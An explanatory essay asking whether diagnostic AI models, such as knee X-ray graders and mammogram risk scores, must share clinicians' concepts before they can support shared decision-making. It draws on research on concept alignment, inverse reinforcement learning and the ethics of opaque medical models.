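# Must diagnostic AI share clinicians' concepts before it can support patients' choices?

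## From an X-ray to a shared decision

Diagnostic AI models are computer programs that take a medical image, such as an X-ray or a mammogram, and return a diagnosis, a severity grade or a probability of disease. Developers usually build them by machine learning. They collect many images labelled with the answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers. The program may end up using patterns that a radiologist would recognise, or patterns that have no name in medicine.

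A diagnosis often leads to a choice between treatments. Medical ethics has come to favour shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together based on the evidence and what the patient cares about. If an AI model supplies part of that evidence, the clinician may have to discuss a result without being able to say what in the image produced it. Knee osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage of the joint wears away, is a useful case for testing whether this matters, because the path from image to choice is short and well studied.

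### The knee and its grade

A retired woman of 67 with a painful knee resembles the typical participant in the Canadian trial described in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty* (Stacey, Hawker and colleagues, 2014; arthroplasty is joint replacement). At the trial's clinic, a doctor decided whether to refer a patient to a surgeon by looking for moderate to severe pain, moderate to severe loss of function, and an abnormal X-ray. In one year, 47% of the clinic's patients had milder disease and went back to their own doctors with advice on non-surgical treatment.

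Cartilage does not show on an X-ray. *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues, 2018) explains that a reader has to estimate cartilage wear indirectly, from the narrowing of the gap between the bones (the joint space) and from changes in the bone itself. Those changes are mainly bone spurs (osteophytes) at the edges of the joint and hardening of the bone under the cartilage (sclerosis). Each of these signs is a clinical concept, or finding, which means a clinician can name it and point to it in an image.

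The Kellgren–Lawrence grade summarizes the signs as a number from 0 to 4. Kellgren and Lawrence proposed it in 1957, and it is the most widely used tool for diagnosing osteoarthritis from X-rays, according to *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016). A common version is as follows.

| Grade | Severity | Bone spurs | Joint space | Other changes in the bone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
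| 0 | None | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Doubtful | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
| 2 | Minimal | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate | Definite narrowing | Some sclerosis, possible deformity |
| 4 | Severe | Large | Marked narrowing | Severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

It is only one version because the 1957 paper did not specify which signs belong to which grade. Later authors defined the grades differently, and Kohn and colleagues cite a review that found five descriptions of the scale in use. A knee with a narrowed joint space and no spurs does not fit any grade. Agreement between readers varies accordingly, from 0.51 to 0.89 in studies since the original, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

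Some insurers require an X-ray grade before they approve a knee replacement. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) note in *Knee-xRAI* that a one-grade disagreement can change the surgical plan or move a patient from conservative treatment to joint injections. Yet the grade is a weak guide to how much a knee hurts. The review *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis* cites a correlation of 0.43 between the two, so the grade accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in pain.

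Much of the research on this disease, and on AI models for it, uses one public dataset, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by the US arthritis institute that helps to fund the project, reports 4,796 participants, 58% of them women, aged 45 to 79 when they joined. The study recruited people who had symptomatic knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of developing it, as *Association Between Volleyball Participation and Knee Osteoarthritis in Community-Dwelling Adults* records, so they were not a sample of the general public. The NYU Data Catalog's entry for the dataset lists yearly X-rays and MRI scans of both knees, along with questionnaires on pain and function, so researchers can compare what an image shows with what the patient reports. A reading centre at Boston University supplied the grades. Severe disease is rare in the dataset. *Interpretable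 and parameter optimized ensemble model for knee osteoarthritis assessment using radiographs* counts 3,448 knees with grade 0 at the first visit and 295 with grade 4.

### How a classifier learns the grade

Suppose the clinic runs the woman's X-ray through an image classifier, a model that assigns an image to one of several categories. The model computes one score for each grade from the brightness of every pixel, using layers of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable weights. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them. A feature is any pattern in the image that the model has learned to compute and use, whether or not it has a clinical name.

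A formula called softmax turns the five scores into probabilities. If the score for grade *j* is *s*ⱼ, then

P(grade *j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)]

For instance, scores of −1, 0, 2, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 1%, 3%, 23%, 64% and 9%. The model gives grade 3 the highest probability, followed by grade 2.

During training, developers compare these probabilities with the grade that human readers gave the same image. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the readers' grade. In the example, the error is about 0.45 if the readers chose grade 3 and about 1.5 if they chose grade 2. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with more images. Tiulpin and colleagues trained their networks on 18,376 knee images from another large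 cohort, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study, in up to 50,000 such steps of 64 images each.

The error is calculated only from the label and the output probability, not from findings such as bone spurs or joint space. Suppose that knees with large spurs also tend to have an unusual bone texture. A model that computes the texture and a model that computes the spurs can then reach the same error, so training does not favor either. The difference shows only on images that have one feature without the other. A model trained to reproduce clinicians' grades can therefore match them closely without using the findings on which clinicians base them.

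Tiulpin and colleagues found something similar when they compared two models. One was a standard network that other researchers had first trained on everyday photographs. The other was their own design, which received only two patches of the X-ray, one from each side of the joint, where readers look for spurs and narrowing. Both models scored 0.83 against the expert grades on a version of the kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The standard network was slightly more accurate (67.5% against 66.7%). But heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the output highlighted spurs in the two-patch model, while in the standard network they often highlighted the centre of the joint, the surrounding fat or the texture of the bone.

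This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers judged the maps by eye, the maps for the standard network were coarser, and a heat map shows where a feature lies but not what it is. An unfamiliar feature is also not necessarily a bad one, and Tiulpin and colleagues mention bone texture as a possibly relevant correlate of the disease. The main concern is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* recounts that models have used chest drains as a proxy for a collapsed lung.

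Tiulpin and colleagues tested their model on 5,960 knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, after using other images from the same dataset to choose between versions of the model. They reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.93 for distinguishing knees of grade 2 or above from the rest. This means the model had a 93% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen knee with osteoarthritis than to a randomly chosen knee without it; guessing would give 50%. Newer models have since appeared, and *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) describes automated grading as comparable to expert readers in some settings.

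AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the knees. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 0.93 unchanged, but it would destroy the model's calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which the disease occurs. In the example above, the model's predicted probability of grade 2 or more is 96%. If it is well calibrated, about 96 of every 100 knees with that output will have osteoarthritis by the readers' standard. A patient weighing a risk needs an accurate probability, so a high AUROC alone does not make the model's output suitable to show her.

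### The choice about surgery

Even if the 96% is well calibrated, the woman learns from it only that her knee very probably has osteoarthritis, not whether to have the joint replaced. Her other options include exercise and other changes in daily life, pain medication and injections.

Knee replacement helps many people a great deal. But in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) report that about 20% of patients gain no clinically meaningful improvement and remain dissatisfied in the longer term. The operation also brings a risk of complications and a period of recovery. One person will accept a one-in-five chance of disappointment in the hope of walking without pain, and another with the same X-ray will not. The decision is therefore preference-sensitive, meaning that there is more than one reasonable option and the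 best one depends on the patient's priorities.

Stacey and colleagues used an equation that shows how much those priorities matter. Patients rated from 1 to 10 how important it was to them to relieve pain, to avoid surgery and to return to their usual activities. With rounded coefficients, the equation is

*S* = −0.34 + 0.39 × (relieve pain) − 0.61 × (avoid surgery) + 0.19 × (return to activities)

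and the predicted probability that the patient chooses surgery is 1 / (1 + exp(−*S*)). Someone who rates the three items 9, 3 and 8 has a predicted probability of about 95%. Someone who rates them 6, 9 and 6 has one of about 9%. No term for the X-ray appears in the equation; everyone in the trial had already qualified for a surgical consultation. It predicts what patients with given values tend to choose, which is a different matter from what they ought to choose, but it does show how far two people can diverge after the image has done its work.

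How should a surgeon bring such priorities into the conversation? Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, proposed a sequence of three steps meant to take a patient from initial preferences to informed ones, which she forms once she understands the options and their likely consequences. After consulting researchers, clinicians and some patients, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) revised the steps in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*:

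1. In team talk, the surgeon tells the woman that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about her goals. The suggested opening is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best."
2. In option talk, they compare the alternatives, with the benefits and harms of each. Decision aids, tools that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them, fit naturally here.
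3. In decision talk, the surgeon asks what matters most to her, and they arrive at a choice that reflects it.

People go back and forth between the steps, and Elwyn and colleagues expect that many will need more than one visit.

At option talk, an AI model can either grade the image, as above, or predict how the operation will turn out. The decision aid that Jayakumar and colleagues tested does the latter. Its developers trained it on records of more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement. It estimates the chance of a worthwhile improvement from the patient's age, weight, other illnesses, current knee function and several other items, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its AUROC for benefit was 0.77, well below that of models that grade images, as expected for a tool that predicts a person's state after surgery rather than an expert's reading of a picture. The tool also records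 how much lasting pain relief the patient wants, whether she is ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk she accepts. The grade therefore affects her options in two ways. It was a condition for being offered surgery, since the trial admitted only patients with grade 3 or 4, and it is also used to predict what surgery would do for her. Whether such tools improve decisions is a question for the trials.

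### Two agreements

This path involves two kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse. The first is concept alignment, which is agreement on the concepts used to describe a situation. The model and the surgeon may or may not agree on whether the feature in the image that raised the grade was a bone spur, or on which cases count as bone spurs. The second is between the surgeon and the patient, who have to reach a shared understanding of what the options are, what each would mean for her life, and which of those consequences she minds most.

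Either agreement can exist without the other. A model may mark the same bone spurs the surgeon would, but the surgeon may book the operation without asking the patient what she wants. A model may also forecast her recovery accurately using features that neither she nor the surgeon could name, and the two may still talk the forecast through carefully.

Some ethicists would object to that second conversation. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, derive four obligations for doctors from the ideal of shared decision-making. Doctors must understand how the patient's condition bears on the need for treatment, have grounds to trust their evidence, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain all this so that the patient can deliberate with them. Gundersen and Bærøe argue that if a doctor cannot tell how or why a model classified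 an X-ray as it did, the doctor becomes less certain of the risks and the patient has to trust blindly. On this view, a clinician's failure to understand the model also undermines the clinician's conversation with the patient.

The question is whether a diagnostic model must interpret image findings as clinicians do before it can support decisions that reflect a patient's priorities. The answer depends largely on what it means to "understand" the model's output. That might require knowing which findings led to the output, in terms the doctor shares, or only knowing how often the output is right for patients like this one, which is roughly how doctors treat many laboratory tests.

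One position is that AI and clinicians must share concepts before the AI can support patients' choices, because clinicians cannot responsibly explain a result, question it or adapt it to a patient's situation if it rests on concepts they do not share. A second is that a prediction is enough, whatever features produce it, provided that thorough testing has shown it to be accurate and well calibrated for the patients concerned. A third is that patients' values must shape the system from the start, because choosing what to predict and when to recommend treatment already favours some priorities over others.

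## The case for agreeing on concepts first

The fullest argument for settling concepts before values concerns AI in general. It comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) observe that most discussion in that field is about giving machines human values, but argue that people and machines must first describe the world with the same concepts. One of their examples is a child who does not yet understand that pouring juice into a taller glass leaves the amount unchanged. The child and an adult may both want fair shares but will disagree about which shares are fair, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

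When a machine uses a clinician's word, the shared word can hide a difference in concepts. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They also use a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist sees a speaker of an unknown language point towards a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing in the speaker's behaviour settles which. It is similarly unclear what a knee model's "grade 3" refers to. The two networks that Tiulpin and colleagues compared agreed with the expert grades equally well, but their heat maps often highlighted different parts of the joint.

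Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had already given the argument a mathematical form in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. In their opening example, a person is standing in a bike lane, and an observer who assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. They argue that people's values depend on the concepts they are using at the time, so an observer who misunderstands the concepts will also misunderstand the values.

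### Inferring values from choices

The equation from the Canadian decision-aid trial used a patient's stated priorities to predict whether she would choose surgery. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of it. In the inverse problem, an observer infers from someone's actions what reward she is pursuing. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) applies this method to the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, where it might reveal that doctors care both about raising the pressure and about keeping fluid out of the lungs.

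The mathematics describes the person's situation as a set of states *s* and actions *a*. A transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A reward function *R* scores each action in each state, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If *ζ* is the record of what the person did, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate reward function:

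P(*R* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*ζ*)

The observer calculates P(*ζ* | *R*) by multiplying, over all the recorded steps, the probability of the action the person took:

P(*ζ* | *R*) = ∏ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ; *R*, *T*)

Here *π* is the policy, which gives the probability of each action for someone who wants *R* and plans well, apart from some random slips. The policy depends on both *T* and *R*. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the true *T*, and so assumes that the person knows how the world works.

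Rane and colleagues drop that assumption. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that leaves out detail to save effort. They write the construal as a second transition function, *T̃*, which describes what the person expects her actions to do. The observer then infers the reward and the construal together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(*ζ*)

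The likelihood is the same product as before, with *T̃* in place of *T*. To infer what the person values, the observer takes each reward function and adds up the probabilities of all the construals paired with it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had tried something similar in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferring people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their weakness for temptation. In one example, someone walks to a doughnut shop two times out of three and to a vegetarian café the other time. Their model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it allows for people who give extra weight to immediate rewards and so may often choose an option they value less overall.

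The comparison with Evans and colleagues also shows how little of the meaning of "concept" the formula retains. *T̃* is a set of expectations about what actions lead to, and the formula does not distinguish wrong expectations that come from a different concept from those that don't. A patient may share every relevant concept with the observer, know exactly what a knee replacement is, and still overestimate how often it fails. Another patient may expect exercise to wear her joint down faster because she understands osteoarthritis as the wearing down of a mechanical part. Correcting her forecast would mean changing how she thinks of the disease.

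### Mazes and human judges

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes on a grid. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks. Most squares in a block stop movement, but a few lighter ones, the "notches", let a walker through. Some simulated walkers know about the notches, and others treat every block as solid. In two of the mazes, a walker who ignores the notches cannot reach the pink goal. Two preferences and two construals make four kinds of walker, and each kind walks all three mazes.

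The difficult case is the walker who prefers pink but does not know about the notches. She reaches the pink goal once and settles for yellow twice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers with high confidence that she prefers yellow. The joint method allows that she may think the blocks are solid, and correctly infers that she prefers pink. Both methods are right about the other three walkers, including the one who prefers yellow and does not know about the notches, so a wrong construal does not always lead to a wrong inference about preference.

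The joint method was almost guaranteed to succeed, since Rane and colleagues gave it the same two construals they had used to create the walkers. They acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings, where a person may be overlooking any of countless things.

A hundred people then saw the same walks and answered two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether she realised that she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred the pink goal. For three of the walkers, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preference correctly. For the difficult one, 70% did. That is well above chance, but the instructions had warned participants that some walkers might not notice the notches, and had told them that every walker goes to her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take a second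 construal into account once someone has pointed it out, whereas a surgeon usually gets no warning that a patient who turns down an operation may construe the choice differently.

Across the four walkers, the participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. Four data points are too few to say much, and the correlations are less informative than they seem, because anyone can reproduce both by scoring each method as completely certain about each walker, with the joint method right about all four and the standard method wrong about one. The whole difference between the correlations comes from that one walker, who prefers pink and misses the notches.

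### A patient declines surgery

The same reasoning applies in an invented clinical example, where a surgeon offers a knee replacement and the patient declines. Her main goal is either to relieve her pain or to avoid surgery, and the two are equally likely before she answers. If she wants relief and knows that surgery usually helps, she declines with probability 0.1. Otherwise she declines with probability 0.9.

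An observer who takes it for granted that she knows surgery usually helps would calculate

P(wants to avoid surgery | declines) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now allow an even chance, whatever she wants, that she wrongly believes surgery to be useless. There are four possibilities instead of two.

| What she wants | What she believes about surgery | Probability before she answers | Chance that she declines | Probability after she declines |
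| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief | It usually helps | 25% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Relief | It is useless | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |
| To avoid surgery | It usually helps | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |
| To avoid surgery | It is useless | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |

The last two rows add up to about 64%, so the refusal is much weaker evidence about her priorities than it first seemed. How much weaker depends on how common the misunderstanding is. If only one patient in ten thought surgery was useless, the total would be 83%.

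Watching her for longer would hardly help. A refusal is equally likely under three of the four possibilities, so even if she declined at every visit for years, the probability that she wants to avoid surgery could never rise from 64% to more than 67%. Asking her what she expects from surgery is far more informative. If she replies that it usually helps, and means it, the probability returns to 90%. If she replies that it is useless, the probability falls to 50%, where it stood before she declined. Her refusal then gives no information about what she wants, and the surgeon should correct her mistake and ask again.

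Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result of this kind. If an observer makes no assumptions about how a person turns wishes into actions, any behaviour is compatible with any values. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because for every sensible account of a person there is another, about equally simple, in which she has the opposite values and reliably acts against them. Observers therefore need assumptions they cannot get from watching behaviour. Rane and colleagues built these assumptions in for the mazes, while the surgeon can get some of the missing information by talking to the patient.

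There is also evidence from medicine that the meaning attached to an option changes the values an observer infers. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 language models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. Tags on each recommendation showed whether it promoted or violated four values: respect for the patient's wishes, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. The researchers used the choices and tags to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to each value.

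They then asked eight physicians to tag the options again without seeing the original tags. On average, two physicians agreed on 59% of the tags. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the calculation with the new tags and the same choices, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2. But the models closest to the physician panel and those furthest from it were largely the same under both sets of tags, presumably because a change in the tags affects models and physicians alike. The study used written cases and measured the values of models and doctors, not patients. Still, the result supports the argument's central premise that an observer who misunderstands what the options mean to the person choosing can misjudge her values, even if the observer records every choice correctly.

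### What the performance bound shows

To show how serious the problem could become, Rane and colleagues cite a mathematical bound. Imagine two assistants that learn from the same person. One models her construal, and the other assumes that she sees the world as it is. Each learns a policy, and *V* is the total discounted reward which that policy would earn in the real task, measured by what the person truly values. Then

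|*V*(with construal) − *V*(without)| ≤ [*γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)²] × *D*

*R*max is the size of the largest reward. *D* is the mismatch between the true transition function and the construed one. For each state and action, one adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and *D* is the largest total. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly as the mismatch or the largest reward increases, or as later rewards count for more.

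But the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be zero. The limit is also loose. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, so two policies can never differ by more than 20. The bound equals 90 × *D*, which passes 20 once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22. If moves in the maze always succeed, a walker who mistakes a notch for a wall has the maximum mismatch of 2, because she is certain of one result and the truth is another. The bound for her is 180, nine times the largest possible loss, so the formula rules nothing out in the mazes that illustrate the theory.

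Rane and colleagues call the bound tight. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves the bound and also calls it tight, supporting this with a three-state example. In that example the loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, but with a discount rate of 0.9 it is 9 × *D*, a tenth of what the bound allows. The theorem also covers a slightly different situation, in which the demonstrator's environment really does work differently, as when someone drives another type of car, whereas a person with a wrong construal acts in the real world but misunderstands it. The example shows that serious harm can occur, which is enough to justify concern, but not how often it occurs in clinics.

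A result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more worrying because it concerns the inferred values themselves. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible policy in the same order. They proved that if the observer is wrong about the transition function, however slightly, the usual methods cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and they suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid it. A decision aid that considers only a short list of priorities does restrict them, but the list would have to include what the patient cares about.

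### Whether concepts have to come first

The formula infers *R* and *T̃* together, so knowing more about either can improve the estimate of the other. It doesn't require agreement on concepts before values, as the word "prerequisite" suggests. In the example of the declined operation, suppose the surgeon already knows that the patient badly wants relief. Her refusal then makes it 90% likely that she believes surgery is useless. The surgeon has used the patient's values to discover a mistake in her beliefs. In the three-talk model of shared decision-making, the surgeon also asks about goals before comparing the options, and returns to what matters most afterwards.

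Rane and colleagues themselves describe agreement between people as something that develops in conversation. Their 2024 paper gives the example of two people who talk about an apple while one pictures a red one and the other a green one. They understand each other well enough, and if the colour matters, one of them can mention it. Later work takes a similar view. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". *Alignment Games* (2026) treats agreement on concepts as part of working together, with the aim of understanding each other well enough for the task.

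These objections don't refute the weaker claim that nobody should be confident about a person's values while ignoring how she understands her situation. How closely two parties' concepts must match then becomes a practical question. Rane and colleagues propose studying how much people's concepts overlap and using that as the minimum for machines. For the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, that minimum might be low, because expert readers often disagree.

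### From the patient's concepts to the clinician's

This theory is even further from showing that a diagnostic model must share clinicians' concepts. It involves two parties, a person who makes choices and an observer who infers her values from them. In the knee clinic, the person is the patient and the observer is the surgeon, or perhaps a decision aid. The model that grades the X-ray is neither, because it does not choose a treatment or infer what anyone wants. The theory therefore gives the surgeon a reason to find out what the patient thinks surgery will do, but no direct reason why the model and the surgeon must mean the same thing by "bone spur".

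Rane and colleagues' 2023 paper includes one example from surgery. If a surgeon unknowingly leaves an instrument inside a patient, an AI assistant should not conclude that the surgeon meant to. The construal in this example is a clinician's, but the AI system is inferring the surgeon's intentions, which is a different task from reading an image.

Applying the theory to the diagnostic model requires a further premise, that the patient's picture of her options depends on the surgeon's, and the surgeon's on the model's output. In the strongest version of the argument, the patient never sees the features the model used. She hears something like "the joint is badly worn, so exercise is unlikely to help much". The surgeon has taken the model's "grade 4" to mean what it means to surgeons, which is large spurs, hardly any joint space and the course such knees usually follow. But suppose the model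 responded to a bone texture that accompanied grade 4 in its training images, and this knee has the texture without the narrowing. The surgeon's forecast is then wrong, and the patient adopts it. Her choice of surgery may fully match her wish for relief, but she has been misled about the alternatives. Asking about her expectations, which would have exposed the misunderstanding in the earlier example, will not expose this one, because she and the surgeon now hold the same mistaken belief.

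Shared concepts would also help the surgeon combine the model's output with other evidence. If the model graded the knee by the same spurs the surgeon can see, its output adds little to the surgeon's own reading. If it used other features, it may have picked up a sign the surgeon missed, or it may have made an error. A surgeon who does not know which features the model used cannot tell these cases apart.

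This step is plausible, but each link in it can fail. A surgeon may see on the X-ray that the joint space is normal and discount the grade. The harm also depends on the surgeon inferring findings from the output, and a forecast from those findings. A model that directly predicts how similar patients fare after surgery would remove the need for these inferences. If its predictions are accurate and well calibrated, the patient can form correct expectations even though nobody can name the features behind them. The argument is therefore strongest for models that output a clinical label and leave the clinician to interpret it. One remedy is to make a model reach its diagnosis through named findings, as concept bottleneck models do.

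Nobody appears to have extended Rane and colleagues' argument from an image model, through a clinician, to a patient's choice. Some work covers the step from model to clinician. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) considers "critical cases", in which one property of the patient is enough for clinicians to make the diagnosis. An AI system counts as aligned only if it diagnoses every such case from that property, so a correct answer reached another way does not qualify. This strict definition does not cover cases in which no single property is decisive, and the critical properties can be difficult to identify without consulting clinicians. *MedPAIR* (2025) examines whether language models that answer medical questions rely on the same information that trainee physicians consider relevant. Its premise is that physicians can better judge an AI suggestion if they know which details it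 is based on.

Neither work deals with what patients want. Chandak and colleagues did study values but used no images. A direct test would compare two equally accurate models, one that uses the clinicians' findings and one that does not. It would measure whether patients advised with the help of each model make choices that match their own priorities.

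## The case that a well-tested prediction is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases, they relied on evidence that the drug helped. Defenders of opaque diagnostic models argue that the same standard should apply to a program that reads X-rays. In their view, if careful testing has established how often the program is right, doctors don't need to be able to name the features it uses.

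Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician may use a model's output once the model has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. Holm defends the rival Explanation View, which also requires an explanation of why the model produced this output for this patient. That explanation might be a heat map without clinical concepts, so someone could accept the Explanation View and still deny that models and clinicians must share concepts.

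Medicine's record gives the Validation View some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting a benefit. The people who took them had more cancer and a higher death rate, and the researchers stopped the trial early. In both cases the doctors shared their concepts with their colleagues and could explain what they were doing, but researchers discovered the mistake only by counting the results.

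The comparison with drugs is limited because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model can lose accuracy when its images come from a different scanner or a different group of patients. The argument therefore supports relying on a model only in the conditions where it has been tested.

### What reliability justifies

Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that if the program is reliable, hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose even though nobody can follow the calculation.

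Developers can gather evidence that a model is reliable in several ways. They can compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, check that a result is not an accident of how they built the model, look at the record of earlier systems, and ask experts to judge the results. Tiulpin and colleagues tested their knee model against expert grades, which provides only some of this evidence.

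Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace such evidence. If a second program produces a heat map or a decision tree to show how the first one reached its answer, the clinician needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Adding a third program would raise the same problem.

They are less consistent about whether a model needs any transparency. Their abstract describes a reliabilism that does not require it, but later in the article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque program is reliable. They are also particularly interested in expert knowledge as a sign of reliability, and an expert who checks a knee model's grades will think in terms of bone spurs and joint space. Testing a model may therefore require clinical concepts even if the model does not use them.

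They also do not think that a reliable output settles what to do. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm and still disagree. On their account, the doctor has to explain to a patient what the treatments would mean for her, which does not require explaining the algorithm.

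Decision theory makes the point more precisely. A patient who chooses by her own priorities could give each option a score:

score of option *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) × *v*(*o*)

Here *x* is the model's output, the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, and *v*(*o*) measures how good or bad that outcome would be for her. The features the model used do not appear in the formula, so two models that lead to the same probabilities will lead her to the same choice.

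However, the formula requires the probability of each outcome under each option, which most diagnostic models don't provide. A knee grade, for example, is not an outcome. The decision aid that Jayakumar and colleagues tested comes closer to providing these probabilities, but records of people who had the operation cannot by themselves show how the same people would have done with exercise instead.

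A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could safely go without that care.

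Both sides can use this example. Doctors have the concept of asthma, so they could see that the prediction conflicted with what they knew about it. If the same error had involved an unnamed pattern in a chest X-ray, nobody would have had that warning. A defender of the Validation View would reply that the developers tested the network against the wrong question, and that a model should be tested for the particular decision it will inform. That is correct, but people first have to think of the right question, and their concepts help them do so.

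### Breast cancer risk without a finding

Some models estimate from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer over the next few years, even when the radiologist sees nothing wrong. Researchers at MIT developed a well-known one, Mirai, and US regulators have authorised commercial products of this kind since 2025. These scores are a good test of the claim that shared concepts must come first, because the radiologist has no finding to compare with the model's output. If shared concepts were strictly required, no patient could use such a score in a decision, however accurate it was.

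Requiring diagnostic AI to share clinicians' concepts seems too strict. Suppose a score puts a woman's five-year risk of cancer at 4%. She can weigh that figure against the inconvenience of extra scans and the worry of false alarms without knowing which pixels produced it. Researchers can check the figure by following women with the same score for five years. If it is accurate, about 40 in every 1,000 should develop cancer in that time.

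But a score can pass this check and still mislead every woman who receives it. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 women have a true risk of 7% and the other 500 have a true risk of 1%. The first group will have about 35 cancers and the second about 5, for a total of about 40, as predicted. Researchers will find the problem only if they divide the women in the right way. They will usually try groups that already have names, such as age bands or levels of breast density, and may miss a division that corresponds to no existing concept.

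A doctor may also know something that the score leaves out, or may not know whether the score includes it. Suppose a woman's risk before the scan was 2%, her score multiplies the odds of cancer by 4, and her family history alone would multiply them by 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the doctor should multiply the odds by 8, which gives a risk of about 14%. If the score already reflects everything the family history predicts, the doctor should multiply by only 4, which gives about 7.5%. A list of the features the model uses would help the doctor guess which is closer to the truth. A study comparing women with the same score, with and without the family history, would directly measure how much the family history adds to the score.

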